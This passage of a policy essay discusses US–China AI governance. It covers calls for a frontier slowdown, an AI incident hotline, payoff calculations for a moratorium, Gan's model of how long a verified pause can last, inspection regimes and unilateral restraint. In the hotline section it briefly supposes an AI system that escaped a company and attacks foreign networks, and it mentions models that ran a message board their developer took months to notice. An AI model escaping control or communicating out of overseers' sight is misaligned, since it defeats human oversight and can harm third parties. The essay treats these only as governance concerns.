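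Amodei (2026) went further in September, calling for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer and that risk prevention needed time to keep up. His three-step plan was to embed evaluators in companies, have industry and democratic governments jointly control the pace of AI, and coordinate with China on safety while keeping US chip controls. Trump rejected the slowdown within days, and China's foreign ministry called the idea fearmongering.

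The two governments cooperated on a smaller measure that same month, a hotline for reporting AI incidents. The White House took steps to set it up and to encourage further cooperation while Trump hosted a state visit from China. Amodei praised these steps in November. If an AI system that had escaped from an American company began attacking Chinese networks, a quick call might stop Beijing from treating the attack as an act of war. Regular use could also weaken each side's belief that the other would never show restraint.

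However, a hotline does not require anyone to test a model, and officials can only report what they know. OpenAI took months to notice its own models' message board. A company may also hesitate to tell its government about an embarrassing failure if that government will then tell a rival government. The hotline would help testing more if officials used it to share the type of flaw, so that testers in both countries could look for it in other models.

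### When would self-interest support a moratorium?

Two governments that distrust each other might still agree to stop developing superintelligence if both expected to do better that way. A simple calculation shows what they would have to believe. Suppose that each government values a safe victory at 1, the present balance of power at 0.6, and defeat or disaster at 0. If both race, each has an even chance of winning and there is a 20 percent chance of disaster. If only one races, it can take more care, so the chance that its AI causes a disaster is 10 percent, and otherwise it wins.

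| What the two governments do | Value to each |
|---|---|
| Both race | 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 |
| Both stop | 0.6 |
| One races while the other stops | 0.9 for the racer, 0 for the other |

Both countries prefer a moratorium to a race, but each would gain by breaking it. Self-interest would keep a country in the moratorium only if racing while the other held back carried more than a 40 percent chance of disaster, because the expected value of racing would then fall below the moratorium's 0.6. Few governments seem to believe the risk is that high. Better tests could raise or lower their estimates.

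Below that level of risk, the agreement needs verification. Suppose a country caught cheating returns to a race worth 0.4. If inspectors catch cheating with probability v, breaking the agreement is worth 0.9 − 0.5v, which falls to 0.6 when v is 60 percent. Inspectors can miss some violations as long as they catch enough others early enough for the other country to respond.

A deal is harder to reach when the rivals are unequal. If one country has a 75 percent chance of winning the race, racing is worth 0.6 to it, the same as the moratorium, so it gains nothing by signing. Racing is worth only 0.2 to its rival. That suggests China should want a moratorium more than the United States does, but a government that expects a moratorium to keep it in second place will value the agreement at less than 0.6.

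### Why growing computing power wears out an agreement

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how long a verified pause could last when a leading country has a follower six months behind. In the model, if the leader stops, the follower needs 12 months to draw level. The follower initially gets 81 percent of its progress from ideas that spread from the leader, so it slows down as the gap closes and there is less left to copy.

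If both countries stop capability research but keep adding chips, a secret project that begins late in the pause advances faster than one that begins early. In the model, computing power doubles every six months, but extra chips bring diminishing returns, so the speed of research at a given level of capability doubles only once a year. The follower would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen position if it began at the start of the pause, but only 5.74 months if it began two years later.

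As a pause continues, the follower needs less time to catch up. The leader then has less time to discover cheating and restart its own research, so inspectors have to monitor more intensively. Both countries will accept this monitoring only while it costs less than they gain from the agreement. In Gan's example, the cost equals the gain 18.9 months into the pause, when the follower needs 6.89 months to catch up.

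| Terms of the pause | How long both countries have reason to keep it |
|---|---|
| Gan's main example | 18.9 months |
| Both also do matched safety research, which each can verify | 25.5 months |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 months |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Not at all |

The AI Futures Project's "Plan A" calls for a 60-month pause, from 2035 to 2040. None of these terms alone would sustain a pause that long, but together they might. A limit on new chips would also help, because growth in computing power shortens the time a pause can last.

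Gan's figures are far more precise than anyone's knowledge allows, because he assumed how much each country values success, what monitoring costs and how much warning the follower needs, and took several other figures from the AI Futures Project. His finding that an agreement has to become stricter over time, and that one that works in its first year may fail in its third even if neither government changes its mind, is more likely to hold up.

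A short pause could still be worthwhile. In Gan's calibration, a year of normal safety research reduces the danger at every later level of capability to 36 percent of what it would have been. At the same rate, 18.9 months would reduce it to about 20 percent for the leader. But the chips that accumulated during the pause would speed up any race that followed, so the countries would have less time to learn more.

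### How caution at home can raise the danger abroad

In Gan's model, the United States could raise global risk by acting first. He examined rules that slow only the leader while the follower races at full speed. Two of them, a ceiling on monthly risk and a lag before new models can work on AI research, made the leader less likely to cause a catastrophe but raised the risk for the world as a whole. The lag is much like Amodei's waiting period.

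In the model, half of all capability growth occurs in the last three months of an 18-month takeoff, and that half accounts for three quarters of the danger. Both rules slow the leader mostly at this late stage, which gives the follower time to catch up when models are already very capable. In Gan's calibration, the follower's safety research is half as productive as the leader's, so its models are more dangerous. Compute floors, which keep some computing power out of capability research, instead spread the delay over the whole takeoff.

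This result depends on the rival ignoring the leader's restraint and learning about safety slowly. It would not follow if China adopted similar rules, or if American companies gave China safety methods it was willing to use. It also concerns long delays to capability research, so it gives little reason not to test a finished model for a few more weeks. But it is a good reason to begin slowing down early and modestly rather than save all caution for the most dangerous months.

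Gan found that the follower takes longer to catch up when it does less research of its own or when fewer ideas reach it. Chip controls can therefore give inspectors as well as testers more time. But they also make Beijing less willing to let the inspectors in, and a company that has smuggled chips has a reason not to declare them.

### What inspectors would have to see

Under Plan A, each country declares its computing power, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and large training runs take place only in audited clusters. Researchers must also work in the open. Counting chips is the easiest part, because frontier training needs thousands of them and a lot of electricity. Inspectors would find it harder to tell what the chips are doing, which would also be a problem under a domestic cap.

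Secret advances in method are even harder to detect. A small team that finds a more efficient way to train models could shorten a future breakout without using a large data centre, which may be why Plan A includes open research as well as audits. Governments would resist open research more than anything else in the plan. Gan cites Coe and Vaynman (2020), who argue that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can threaten a country's security. Gan's figures count only the resources spent on monitoring, so they understate the burden governments would feel.

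An agreement to test models would be less intrusive than an agreement to stop building them. Each country could run the same tests on the other's released models and compare results. American and British testers already do this with Chinese open-weight models, without asking permission. Chinese testers have less access to closed American models, so a fair arrangement would have to give them more. Tests of released models would not cover the models each side uses internally, where a flaw could do harm first.

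### Restraint without a signature

One country could also move first, hoping to persuade the other. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try hard to negotiate. If China still seemed determined to race, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing, while the US government tried to slow China down. He thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years of slower development, far more time than any American lead could provide.

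Gan's figures suggest that the leader could halt completely without losing its lead at once, because a follower six months behind would need a year to catch up. But the lead in released models may be only three months, and a Chinese laboratory might rely less on American ideas than the follower in Gan's model does. Even a slowdown that preserves the lead shortens the time a rival would later need to catch up, so the longer the leader slows down alone, the less time it has to slow down further without losing the lead.

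A gesture of this kind persuades a rival only if the rival can see it and believes that it requires a real sacrifice. Anthropic's delay does not yet meet either condition, because nobody outside the company can confirm that pretraining has stopped, and the company's shares rose on the news. Anthropic could make the delay verifiable at little expense by letting an embedded evaluator check its training records and announce in January whether the company had kept its word. Officials in Beijing might distrust an American evaluator, but the evaluator's findings would be better evidence than an essay by the company's chief executive.
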